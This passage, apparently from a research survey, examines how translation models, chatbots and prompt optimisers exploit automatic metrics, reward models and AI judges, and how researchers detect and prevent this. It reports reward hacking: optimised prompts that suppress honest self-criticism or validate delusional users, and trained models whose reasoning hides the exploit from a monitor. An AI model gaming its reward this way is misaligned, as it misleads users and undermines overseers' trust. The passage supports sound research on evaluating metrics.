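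Giving COMET a reference steers the search towards a correct translation, which partly explains the difference between the two versions. With the reference-based version, the search raised the average COMET score from 0.50 to 0.84 and the average score on UniTE, the held-out metric, from 0.30 to 0.47. But choosing the best of the 40 original translations with the same metric and reference had already raised the UniTE score to 0.48, so the thousands of edits raised the COMET score further without improving the held-out score.

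### Optimising several metrics together

The same algorithm can improve translations if the target is harder to exploit. Jon and Bojar summed the scores from BLEU and both versions of COMET, and used MBR in place of the human reference. The result scored higher on UniTE than the translation model's own first choice for 62% of sentences and lower for 35%. The average score rose on all four held-out metrics. With reference-based COMET alone as the target, UniTE rose for 54% of sentences and fell for 39%.

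A fairer comparison is with MBR selection from the original 40 translations, using the same sum of metrics. The evolved translations scored better than the selected ones on two held-out metrics and worse on the other two. Combining the metrics clearly made the search safer, but it is less clear that editing produced better translations than selection. No one rated the translations, and two of the four held-out metrics were also versions of COMET.

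The search takes a lot of computation, which limits how far these results generalize. Each sentence requires up to 600,000 scores. With both versions of COMET in the target, 150 sentences took five days on one graphics card, or about 48 minutes per sentence. Jon and Bojar therefore didn't tune the algorithm's settings, and tested only Czech to English. Their counts are good evidence that one version of COMET was weaker than the other, but the percentages could be quite different for other languages or longer texts.

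### Language models as editors

Most random edits produce gibberish. A language model can propose fluent edits instead. It can also put a suspected weakness into words, which lets researchers test the same weakness on many outputs.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) presents a search of this kind for reward models. A language model reads several answers to the same request and their rewards, then suggests features that might explain the high scores. For each feature, another model makes minimal edits to existing answers to produce pairs that differ, as far as possible, only in that feature. The search then measures how much the feature raises the reward on average and how often an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the answer with the feature. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the reward and the judge picks the answer with it less than half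 the time. This applies the two-part criterion to a feature instead of a single output.

The search keeps the features with the best trade-offs between high reward and low approval from the judge, asks a language model for variations on them, and repeats. The table shows how it found one of the stranger biases of Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time ranked first on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2. In this example, users asked for the assistant's opinion on politics.

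| Step | Feature | Average change in reward | Share of pairs in which the judge picked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The search went in this direction because one of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo. The first two features were kept because they lowered the judge's reward so much. A search that kept only high-reward features would probably have dropped them and never reached the spacing.

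A more worrying result was that, when users asked about plausible but made-up events, the search found that the reward model gave higher rewards to answers with an uncited quotation from an official. Wang and colleagues suspected a more general problem, so they wrote a broader feature by hand, specific but subtly false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge picked those answers only 15.6% of the time. The search had found a special case of the broader weakness, so it is worth having a person read the results and try more general versions.

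Of the 17 biases the search proposed, 10 held up on new requests according to both the reward model and the judge. The researchers had already limited the candidates to biases that people would find undesirable, but they didn't collect human ratings of the pairs.

*BiasScope* (2026) applies a similar approach to AI judges. A teacher model inserts possible biases into a dataset. The system then tests which ones sway the judge on separate data and adds those to a library that guides the next round.

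### Editing the prompt instead of the output

A language model can also edit the generator's instructions, which changes every output at once. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) did this in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* with an existing method called GEPA. An optimiser model reads the current system prompt, a batch of answers and their scores, then writes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same batch, it joins a pool of candidates for further editing.

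In one of their three tasks, a model had to connect two words through a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair appears in a common phrase, as "step" and "game" do in "step up your game". It also had to list every reason why a pair might be invalid. An AI judge read the whole response and decided which pairs were valid, so an honest list of flaws could lower the score. Prompts that made the model skip the criticism often contained explicit instructions to do so, such as to assert that every connection is valid.

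Across the three tasks, optimising the prompt raised the flawed score and generally lowered a separate measure of what the researchers wanted. They then had a language model delete the exploitative instructions from the finished prompts. This lowered the flawed score and raised the separate measure, which is good evidence that those instructions had caused the problem. Researchers can't run a comparable test on "molluscan stalkier", so they have to guess which property of the words raised the score.

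Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times more calls to the answering model to converge than prompt editing did. But prompt editing often ended with lower scores, and in two of the three tasks no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning. The optimiser models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, also seemed to avoid suggesting exploits until the researchers explicitly asked for them. A search may therefore find nothing only because the optimiser held back exploits. All three tasks had simple exploits that a model can carry out without step-by-step reasoning, so more complex exploits may be less visible in the prompt.

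Prompt editing can produce exploits even when no one asks for them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which an AI judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords when assessing a system's written rationales. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every rationale began with boilerplate full of those keywords. According to Wahi, the rationales' pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

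*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a similar case from Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues, who were evolving prompts to make a chatbot give unsafe responses. They scored each prompt by a reward model's estimate that the response was unsafe. The search began to favour prompts whose safe responses the reward model misclassified as unsafe, so it was exposing flaws in the reward model rather than in the chatbot. Switching to a judge that compares responses made the search more resistant to this problem.

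It is not yet clear whether evolving proposals is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues report evidence that their repeated rounds beat a single large round with the same number of proposed features. But each round of evolution also uses many tokens to show the model earlier attempts. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) analysed logs from mathematics and system-optimisation tasks, and found that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens. Both findings could be right, because Wang and colleagues compare methods at an equal number of proposed features, while the 2026 paper compares them by tokens used.

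### When selection brings real gains

Choosing outputs by metric score is also a normal way to improve a system, and sometimes it works very well. The human ratings that Tan and colleagues collected for English to Japanese show gains at all five model sizes:

| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
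| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The human references averaged 73.5. The gains for the small models are far too large to explain by exploitation of the metric alone. The gains for the two largest models are less certain because the test used only 50 segments per model.

The annotators saw only translations made with one candidate or with 1,024, so we can't tell from their ratings where the improvement stopped. The automatic scores give some indication. For English to Chinese, more than half of the 72-billion-parameter model's gain on xCOMET came from the first eight candidates. Averaged over the six high-resource language pairs, BLEU and chrF++ improved up to about 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly, while the neural metrics kept rising. The later candidates may have exploited the neural metrics, or they may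 just have been good paraphrases.

Kovacs and colleagues found that selection with a single metric generally did not beat greedy decoding, and they proposed an explanation for the gains reported in earlier studies. Older translation systems often wrote awkward sentences, so a metric that favoured fluent text could improve translations considerably. Modern language models already write fluently, and the same preference can now lead to translations that read well but are less accurate. When MetricX was used to choose English translations of Chinese user reviews, the average penalty for fluency errors fell from 0.51 to 0.22, while the penalty for accuracy errors rose from 1.23 to 2.36. In MBR, MetricX compares candidates only with each other, not with the source, so a mistake that many candidates share can count as agreement between them.

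Combining metrics worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each of many metrics, including MetricX, COMET, BLEURT and chrF, and chose the candidate with the best average rank. Human raters judged these translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding. This ensemble did best overall and in five of the six language pairs.

This is probably because different metrics make different mistakes. In the example about the seller's stock, MetricX and xCOMET gave the mistranslation high scores, but COMET and COMETKiwi did not, and the ensemble chose a correct translation. The human evaluation result also gives some support to the idea behind Jon and Bojar's summed target, although it tested selection, not editing.

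### Which method to use

Best-of-n is a sensible place to start because it is simple and takes little compute. Its exploits come from the generator's own output, so a real system that selects with the same metric could select them too. A researcher looking for exploits should optimise one metric at a time, because an ensemble suppresses the mistakes the search is meant to find. It helps to record the top-scoring output at several values of n, and to include a generator that is weak at the task, since its samples contain a wider range of errors.

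MBR is the natural choice if the metric needs a reference but the system won't have one when it is used. If a type of error keeps appearing, the next step is to insert it into good translations and score them against human references, as Amrhein and Sennrich did. This separates weaknesses of the metric from side effects of using machine translations as references.

A genetic algorithm makes sense when selection has found little and the question is how badly the metric can fail. It suits short texts and metrics that are cheap to run. At a tenth of a cent per call to an AI judge, 600,000 scores for a single sentence would cost $600. Many of the results will be gibberish, which matters if the metric will filter untrusted text but much less if it will only rank competent systems.

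Language-model editors suit expensive judges and longer answers, where random word changes rarely help. They are also the best option for describing a weakness in a way that someone can test and fix. Researchers should explicitly ask the editor for exploits, and compare the evolutionary rounds with independent proposals on the same token budget to check whether the rounds improve the results.

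## Training a generator against the metric

Unlike selection and editing, training changes the generator's weights, so an exploit that first appeared in a single sample can become the generator's normal output. Developers train on metrics to improve their systems, as some WMT teams do. Researchers can also train on a metric to test it, because the changes in the generator's output show what the metric rewards.

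### How a rare flaw becomes a habit

In each training step, the generator produces several outputs for an input, and the metric scores them. The training algorithm then makes the outputs that scored above average more probable and the others less probable. The updated generator produces the outputs for the next step.

Under best-of-n, an exploit that appears in one sampled output in 500 stays that rare however long the search runs. If each round of training instead raises the odds of the exploit by 10%, it appears in half of all outputs after about 65 rounds and in more than 95% after 100. The exploit also spreads from one input to others because the generator uses the same weights for all of them.

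Minimum risk training (MRT), an older method from machine translation, minimises an expected loss:

R(θ) = Σ over (x, y) Σ over ŷ in Y(x) of P(ŷ | x; θ) · Δ(ŷ, y)

Here x is a source sentence, y is its reference and ŷ is a candidate translation. P is the probability that a generator with weights θ gives to the candidate, and Δ is the loss, such as 1 minus the metric's score. In theory Y(x) contains every possible translation, but in practice it is a small set of candidates.

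Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer method, samples a group of G outputs and compares each output's reward r with the rest of the group. The result is the output's advantage:

A_k = (r_k − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

The table applies both methods to four invented translations of "Il treno parte alle nove" ("The train leaves at nine"). The metric in this example wrongly gives its highest score to the untranslated source. For MRT, the table shows each output's probability times the distance of its score from the average of 0.70, which is how strongly one step pushes that output up or down.

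| Output | Probability | Score | MRT push | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The train leaves at nine" | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.05 | +0.63 |
| "The train part at nine" | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.03 | −0.63 |
| "The train leaves" | 0.15 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −1.26 |
| "Il treno parte alle nove" | 0.05 | 0.90 | +0.01 | +1.26 |

Under MRT, the copied source at first gets only a fifth of the push that the correct translation gets, because the generator rarely produces it. Under GRPO, the copied source gets twice the advantage of the correct translation, but only when it is sampled, which happens in about 19% of groups of four. Under both methods, the more often the generator copies the source, the more often training rewards copying.

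Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it trains just as hard on small score differences as on large ones. If all four outputs were good translations with scores of 0.911, 0.909, 0.908 and 0.912, their advantages would be exactly the same as in the table. This is a problem because metrics are poor at choosing between good translations of the same sentence.

GRPO normally penalizes the model being trained for drifting from the starting model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them. *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026) trains a model to rewrite source sentences so that a translation system handles them better, and it uses a KL penalty specifically to discourage nonsense that exploits the metric. The penalty's effectiveness depends on its size, and a large penalty also holds back real improvements.

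### BLEURT's universal translations

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used MRT to compare six metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore (which rates a text by the probability a language model gives it), BLEURT, COMET and UniTE. They trained ordinary translation models between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. They then fine-tuned each model on one metric at a time, with 12 candidate translations per sentence, and kept the version that scored highest on that metric.

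After training on BLEURT, the English–German model translated many unrelated sentences into the same German hotel review, a clumsy text about a good location and obliging staff that contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit". Two nearly identical versions of the review made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT, which compares a translation only with the reference, gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation. Researchers can also search for these texts directly, without training a generator.

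BARTScore had universal translations too. The German–English model trained on it often produced nothing but the word "Mallorca!" over and over.

The table shows how far BLEU changed when the researchers trained on three of the other metrics.

| Direction | Trained on BLEURT | Trained on BARTScore | Trained on COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | −100.0% | −100.0% | −14.8% |
| English to Chinese | −96.8% | −100.0% | −5.9% |
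| English to Finnish | −51.2% | −100.0% | −12.2% |
| German to English | −1.3% | −99.7% | −5.1% |
| Chinese to English | −7.1% | −98.0% | −7.1% |
| Finnish to English | −3.7% | −7.9% | −2.6% |

BARTScore failed in five of the six directions. BLEURT failed badly when the target language was German or Chinese, and partly when it was Finnish, where COMET fell by only 8%. When the target language was English, training on BLEURT caused no collapse, and COMET and UniTE rose along with it. The small falls in BLEU are hard to interpret, since a good paraphrase also loses points on BLEU. The falls of more than 90% are easier to interpret, because COMET fell below zero in the same runs.

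Training on COMET, UniTE, BERTScore or BLEU never led to a collapse, and Yan and colleagues suggest that COMET and UniTE may be more robust. However, the amount of optimisation differed between metrics. COMET's score peaked within 800 training steps in every direction, while BLEURT's kept climbing for 5,750 steps on English to German. Jon and Bojar's genetic algorithm also found many exploits in COMET, so its flaws may just be harder to find by training a generator against it. Yan and colleagues also point out that comparing metrics can't reveal a flaw that all of them share.

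They blame the two failures on different causes. The English–German training corpus contains many similar hotel reviews, so a translation model easily learns to produce one. BLEURT's own training data came partly from translation corpora, which may be why it doesn't penalize such text. BARTScore's failure may come from its design, because a language model can easily predict simple repeated words. When they used a version of BARTScore that measures how well the translation predicts the reference, they found suffixes that could be added to a correct translation without lowering its score.

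These explanations are plausible but untested. Removing the hotel reviews and retraining would have tested them directly. Hotel reviews are unlikely to fully explain the BLEURT result, since the English–Chinese model was trained on a different corpus and also collapsed.

Two changes prevented the collapse on English to German. The first was mixing MRT with the ordinary training objective, which rewards the model for predicting each word of the reference. This worked best when MRT had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6. The second was training on BLEURT together with BERTScore or COMET. Combining BLEURT and COMET raised the COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. No one rated the translations, and these gains are weaker evidence than they look because COMET was part of the reward and UniTE uses the same pretrained language model as COMET.

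### Translation models that stopped translating

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026, *Mending the Holes*) wanted to improve translation for languages with few human translations to train on. They therefore trained on source sentences alone, using reference-free MetricX as the reward. The scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best.

After training with only this reward, LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter model, produced output in the wrong language 92.43% of the time, up from 7.67% before. MetricX can't identify the requested language. It also gave good scores to outputs with other serious errors, as these examples show.

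| Requested direction | What the model produced | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| French to German | An Italian translation | −0.35 |
| English to Chinese | A paraphrase in English | −0.66 |
| English to Chinese | The Chinese translation, written out twice | −2.91 |
| English to Spanish | A Spanish translation with an added sentence about antibiotics | −3.11 |

xCOMET had similar flaws. It gave 97.90 out of 100 to a Korean translation of a sentence that the model was supposed to translate into Chinese.

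One exploit is to write the translation twice. MetricX and xCOMET can each work with or without a reference, and they receive all their inputs joined into one text. Liu and colleagues think the metric therefore treats the second copy as a reference, which matches the first. A model with half a billion parameters learned to repeat its translation in 100% of its outputs, but the larger models never did.

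The training included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which plainly wasn't enough to keep LLaMAX writing in the right language.

### Adding checks to the reward

Liu and colleagues kept MetricX but added two checks. The combined reward is

- r = −25, if the output is in the wrong language
- r = q + 20F, otherwise

where q is the MetricX score and F measures word alignment. To calculate F, a multilingual language model finds pairs of source and output words with similar meanings in context. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the output, and recall is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the source. F is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R).

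For example, suppose each of the five words in "Il treno parte alle nove" pairs with one word in "The train leaves at nine". Then F is 1, which adds 20 points. The padded version "The train leaves at nine, so passengers should arrive early" has the same five pairs but ten words, so its precision is 0.5, its F is 0.67, and it gets 13.3 points. Padding would raise the total score only if MetricX scored the padded version almost 7 points higher. Leaving words out also lowers F, because it lowers recall.

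Word alignment also creates a loophole, because a word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself. The language check therefore first uses a program to find and mask passages in a second language. Another program then identifies the language of the remaining text, and only the unmasked words count towards F.

The researchers trained LLaMAX with each version of the reward. In the table, spBLEU is a form of BLEU that splits words into smaller pieces so it works across many languages. The xCOMET scores use references, and any output in the wrong language gets the minimum score. Both scores cover translation out of a set of representative languages.

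| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.67% | 83.02 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.00 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.09 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| All three parts | 4.44% | 65.24 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human reference | 0.00% | 62.04 | – | – |

The language check nearly eliminated the worst failure, but spBLEU was still lower than before training. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to padding, and training with word alignment brought the length of the outputs close to that of the references. The model trained without word alignment scored slightly higher on xCOMET, so a developer who checked only xCOMET would have chosen the wordier model.

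### Did the translations improve?

Liu and colleagues tested the full method on 1,414 language directions, into and out of seven languages. For LLaMAX, the average spBLEU rose from 17.27 to 19.49 and xCOMET from 64.97 to 71.34. The average score from a Gemini 3 Flash judge, which was also given the reference, rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100. Qwen3-8B and TranslateGemma-4B also improved on average, but by less. Qwen3-8B's spBLEU for translation into English fell slightly, from 29.22 to 28.59.

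Some of the gain on the neural metrics may not reflect better translations. For comparison, the researchers sampled 32 translations per sentence, picked the best with the same combined reward, and trained LLaMAX to imitate them. This achieved about 70% of GRPO's gain in spBLEU but only 36% of its gain in xCOMET. GRPO may have found improvements that spBLEU barely reflects, or it may have exploited weaknesses shared by MetricX and xCOMET more heavily. spBLEU isn't a fully independent check, because the researchers used it on separate validation data to choose the weight of 20 for word alignment.

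Human raters compared LLaMAX before and after training in two directions. They saw the two translations in random order and could call them equal.

| Direction | Preferred the trained model | Equal | Preferred the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

This is good evidence of real improvement in those two directions, but only one of them, English to Kannada, is among the 1,414. The raters also did not compare the full reward with the simpler versions, so the evidence for word alignment still comes only from automatic metrics.

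### Chatbots with one reply for everything

The same thing happens outside translation. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, trained the chatbot Blenderbot against six metrics that score a reply from the conversation alone. They used three datasets of everyday conversations, repeated each experiment ten times and examined the highest-scoring run.

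Blenderbot almost always converged on one of three strategies. It gave a fixed reply to everything, copied parts of the conversation, or filled a template with words from the conversation. Here are some examples with their average scores, next to the average scores of replies written by people.

| Metric and dataset | Reply after training | Score | Human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE, DailyDialog | Good wishes, then "What kind of car did you get?" | 0.985 | 0.898 |
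| ATT, Empathetic Dialogues | "I know right? I felt SO SO ASHAmed of myself." (and more) | 0.731 | 0.120 |
| USR-Ret, DailyDialog | Copied from the conversation | 0.998 | 0.928 |
| USR-Full, DailyDialog | A template about not being sure, filled with copied words | 7.091 | 7.904 |

In one conversation, someone asks a business contact whether his superior has given an answer. MAUDE gave a score of 0.99 to a reply that asked about a car. The degenerate replies outscored human ones in 15 of the 18 combinations of metric and dataset.

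Some of these metrics were already weak. On one dataset, ATT's correlation with crowdworkers' ratings was slightly negative. But USR-Ret and USR-Full had correlations between 0.52 and 0.61, which is fairly high for this task, and copying still got undeservedly high scores on both.

Deriu and colleagues got a score of 9.429 from USR-Full by pasting in the conversation as the reply. Training missed this much better exploit, which a person could think of in a minute. The template it found scored below the human replies, which makes USR-Full look like the most robust metric in the table. A failed attack by training is therefore weak evidence that a metric is safe, and it makes sense to try a few trivial outputs by hand as well.

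### Reading an exploit in a prompt

An exploit is easy to spot when the generator keeps producing the same hotel review. When the reward comes from an AI judge and the outputs are long and fluent, finding the exploit can take a lot of reading. Optimising the prompt instead of the weights makes this easier, because the optimiser has to write the strategy into the prompt.

In Biddulph and Carroll's word-chain task, honest self-criticism could lower the score, and one optimised prompt banned any expression of doubt. With this prompt, the model used the exploit in 92% of its responses. A language model cut the prompt from 1,787 characters to 663 by removing whatever did not help the score. The ban remained in the shorter version, so a reader could tell that it contributed to the score.

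In another task, simulated users asked about delusional ideas, and the reward favoured agreement only if a user's history showed uncritical trust in AI. One optimised prompt described the two kinds of user and instructed the model to validate the beliefs of trusting users. Models trained by reinforcement learning also treated the two groups differently, but their written reasoning rarely explained why. Across all three tasks, among models that often used the exploit, an AI monitor detected it more reliably from the optimised prompts than from the trained models' reasoning.

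Biddulph and Carroll also combined the two methods. They first trained a model by reinforcement learning, then showed its answers and scores to the prompt optimiser and asked for instructions that would reproduce them. This can turn a habit stored in the model's weights into text that a person can check.

However, a prompt contains only what the optimiser needed to add. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised itself whatever the prompt, so the optimised prompts didn't need to mention self-criticism. In rare cases, a prompt also caused the exploit indirectly, in a way that was hard to recognise. The method is probably better at finding strategies than strange strings, because an optimiser that writes sensible instructions is unlikely to suggest answering everything with "Mallorca!".

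### Warning signs during training

The training score rises whether the outputs are getting better or worse, so developers have to measure other things. Loss of variety is one of the clearest signs that outputs are getting worse. Yan and colleagues calculated the entropy of the test translations, which is highest when every translation is different. For 3,003 sentences the maximum is 11.55 bits, and the human references reached it. Translations from the model trained on BLEURT had an entropy of only 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 different sentences appearing equally often.

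In one of Deriu and colleagues' runs, the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92 while the share of identical replies went from 0 to 94%. The language-model loss, which is low when the chatbot is very sure of its next word, fell from about 4 to 0.5. They also tried to identify the three strategies automatically:

- Fixed reply: the most common reply makes up more than 70% of the total.
- Copying: the average BLEU score between reply and conversation is above 0.2.
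- Template: exact repeats are rare, but the replies draw on few different words and share some with the conversation.

These rules identified the strategy in 13 of 18 cases. One chatbot they missed shuffled the same few words into different orders, so exact repeats were uncommon. Its ratio of different words to total words was close to zero, so checking that ratio would have revealed the strategy.

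Falling variety can also be harmless. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason before translating. Its reasoning soon shrank to stock sentences, and the three most common made up about 73% of the total for Chinese to English. The translations still improved. The model turned out not to need the reasoning, which is disappointing but isn't an exploit of the metric.

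Changes in output length are a useful but ambiguous sign that a model is exploiting the metric. LLaMAX's average output length halved when it was trained on MetricX alone, probably in part because it had switched to languages that need fewer tokens. With the language check, its outputs averaged 79 tokens, compared with 62 for the references. The extra length may be padding, but it doesn't show that training caused the padding, because the untrained model averaged 83. It is better to compare lengths within one target language and to look at the longest outputs separately.

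A held-out metric of a different type can reveal a problem before anyone reads the outputs. When Ye and colleagues used only COMET or COMETKiwi as the reward, the reward stayed high while BLEU fell rapidly. They found the model was writing vague paraphrases or copying words from the source. They then added BLEU to the reward, and both scores rose. BLEU was then no longer held out, so a further check would need another metric or human raters.

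It also helps to save the model often and read a fixed set of outputs from each version. Early in the BLEURT run, before the hotel reviews took over, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE scores had all risen, though BLEU and BERTScore had fallen. A version from that stage might have been worth keeping, but someone would have had to read its translations to know.

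## Finding outputs that score well for any input

Some outputs score well whatever the input is. No sentence is a correct translation of a thousand different sentences, so if one text gets a high average score over a whole test set, the metric must be flawed. Input-independent outputs are therefore the easiest sanity test for a metric, because they require neither human ratings nor a held-out metric. BLEURT's universal translations were a by-product of training, but researchers can also search for such texts directly.

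### One text that outscores real translations

In *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025) looked for a single text with the highest possible average COMET score. Their method started as the winning entry in a Japanese competition to find weaknesses in metrics.

COMET turns the source, the translation and the reference into one embedding each, and a small network computes a score from the three. The search has three steps:

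1. Find the best embedding. Keep everything else fixed and use gradient descent to adjust the translation's embedding, so that the average score over the WMT 2023 test set rises.
2. Turn the embedding into text. A language model trained to reconstruct sentences from their embeddings writes 1,024 candidates, and the search keeps the one with the highest average score.
3. Improve the text one token at a time. At each position, try all 250,000 tokens in COMET's vocabulary and keep the best. Stop when no replacement helps.

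The researchers ran the search separately for English to Japanese and English to German, then tested the results on WMT 2024 data. For comparison, M2M100, a translation model with 418 million parameters, translated every sentence individually.

| Output | COMET, Japanese | chrF, Japanese | COMET, German | chrF, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 translations | 71.4 | 21.4 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
| Best embedding (step 1) | 91.1 | – | 97.1 | – |
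| Reconstructed sentence (step 2) | 61.3 | 4.2 | 46.6 | 16.3 |
| Final text (step 3) | 79.1 | 2.7 | 67.8 | 12.6 |

The embedding from step 1 scores extremely well, but possibly no text has that embedding. Step 2 produced a fairly natural Japanese sentence with a mediocre score. Step 3 turned this sentence into a jumble of several writing systems that outscored M2M100. Deguchi and colleagues call it a hub text because its embedding suits many different sources and references. Its scores varied less from sentence to sentence than M2M100's (a standard deviation of 6.9 against 15.4).

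M2M100 is a weak baseline, and the German hub text beat it by less than two points, so the 2023 competition gives a more informative comparison. The Japanese hub text scored 83.1 on that year's test set, above six of the real systems, although the best system scored 88.2. The search used the same test set, which favors the hub text, but its lead over M2M100 was even larger on new data from 2024. WMT has used automatic scores to decide which systems people evaluate, so a hub text could have taken a real system's place in the human evaluation.

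The Japanese hub text did less well in other language pairs. It scored 63.4 for Japanese to English, 62.1 for English to German and 60.7 for German to English, while M2M100 scored 69.1, 66.0 and 75.6. Deguchi and colleagues describe this as generalising across languages, which seems generous, though scores above 60 are still far too high for such a text. To beat M2M100 in another language, an attacker would probably have to run a new search. For Japanese, the token-by-token step of the search took under two hours on eight graphics cards.

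This text is easy to catch because chrF or a language check would reject it. As the researchers point out, the sentence from step 2 reads naturally and would be much harder to detect, but it scored ten points below M2M100, so their search did not find a text that was both natural and competitive. They also tested only COMET's default 2022 version.

### Why embeddings have hubs

In spaces with many dimensions, some points are close to a surprisingly large share of the others. This is called hubness. It is easiest to see in a simple metric such as CLIPScore, which rates an image caption by the cosine similarity between the caption's embedding and the image's, a measure of how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai, 2026) shows that the best hub embedding for this metric can be computed without a search, by scaling every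 image embedding to length 1 and taking the average.

Suppose two different images have a cosine similarity of c on average. Then the average of n image embeddings has a mean similarity to those images of

√(c + (1 − c)/n),

which approaches √c as n grows. If c is 0.25, the central point has a similarity of about 0.5 to each image, so it is twice as close to them as they are to one another.

A hub also doesn't have to be very close to an image's embedding to score well. With one popular CLIP model, captions written by people had an average CLIPScore of 0.759. CLIPScore multiplies the cosine similarity by 2.5, so the average similarity between an image and a correct caption was only about 0.30. The hub text scored 0.842 on unrelated images, a similarity of about 0.34.

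The researchers found a separate hub text for each of ten CLIP-style models. On MSCOCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, all ten models scored their hub text above the human captions. On a second dataset, nocaps, five did. The nocaps result is the fairer test because the search had used MSCOCO images. Several of the hub texts contained words such as "photo" or "photographer", which suggests that they score well partly because such words are common in the captions CLIP was trained on.

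Hub texts can also damage image search. Adding one copy of a hub text to a collection of MSCOCO captions reduced the share of images whose top result was a correct caption from 70.4% to 41.1% with the worst-affected model.

COMET computes its score with a network instead of a cosine, so the formula doesn't apply exactly. But the intuition probably does, and the search for COMET's hub embedding started from the average of the reference embeddings. Separate embeddings can't be the only cause of input-independent exploits, because BLEURT encodes the translation and the reference together and still had universal translations.

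### Nonsense that a language model finds predictable

Some generators are tested without any input. Diffusion language models, which refine many words of a text in parallel instead of writing them in order, are often asked simply to produce text that resembles web pages. The usual metric is generative perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to an ordinary language model, typically GPT-2 Large. If G is the generator, R(x) is the probability that GPT-2 gives to text x, and L is the number of tokens in each text, then

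generative perplexity = exp( (1/L) · average over x from G of −log R(x) ).

Lower scores are better. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) explains why this formula rewards repetition. The average inside it equals H(G) + KL(G‖R), where H(G) is the generator's entropy and KL(G‖R) measures how far its texts depart from what GPT-2 would write. A generator can therefore improve its score by writing more like GPT-2 or by writing fewer different texts.

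For example, suppose GPT-2 could write only three texts, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A generator that matched these probabilities exactly would average 1.5 bits per text, but one that always wrote the first text would average 1 bit and so get a better score.

Researchers know about this problem, so they usually also report the entropy of the words within each sample. This detects a text that repeats one word over and over, but not a generator that writes the same varied text every time.

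Franca and Tong built four generators that involve no training and use only word and phrase counts from a collection of web pages:

- Top-k picks every token at random from the k most common ones.
- Mirror does this for the first half of the text, then copies it for the second half.
- Periodic lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency, and starts again when it reaches the end of the list.
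- Phrase bank strings together common five-token phrases at random.

The table compares them with human text and two real diffusion models. Word entropy is in nats, and higher means more varied.

| Source | Generative perplexity | Word entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion model) | 19.3 | 5.39 |
| Plaid (diffusion model) | 20.7 | 5.32 |
| Periodic, 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 |
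| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 |
| Top-k | 99.9 | 3.78 |

Periodic did much better still with other list lengths. In the settings where its word entropy (5.18 to 5.64) fell within the range of the real models, its perplexity was 4.73 to 7.14, which means a list of common words scored far better than human writing on this metric.

This is probably because GPT-2 predicts the list poorly the first time and then copies it from earlier in the text. Each text has 1,024 tokens, so a list of 400 tokens appears about two and a half times. If the repeats add almost nothing to the total loss, halving the list's length would halve the average loss per token. The score is the exponential of that average, so a score of 19.6 would fall to its square root, about 4.4, which is close to the bottom of the measured range.

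The other three generators are weaker evidence. Top-k and Phrase bank had lower word entropy than any of the real models, so the existing safeguard would probably have flagged them. Mirror is the only other generator with normal word entropy, and its score was typical for a diffusion model.

### What people and AI judges preferred

Franca and Tong also ran a human evaluation. Nine people made 300 comparisons between 35-word openings, choosing the more fluent and coherent one without knowing the source. The openings came from real text and twelve trained models. The researchers left out the four untrained generators because their text is obviously incoherent.

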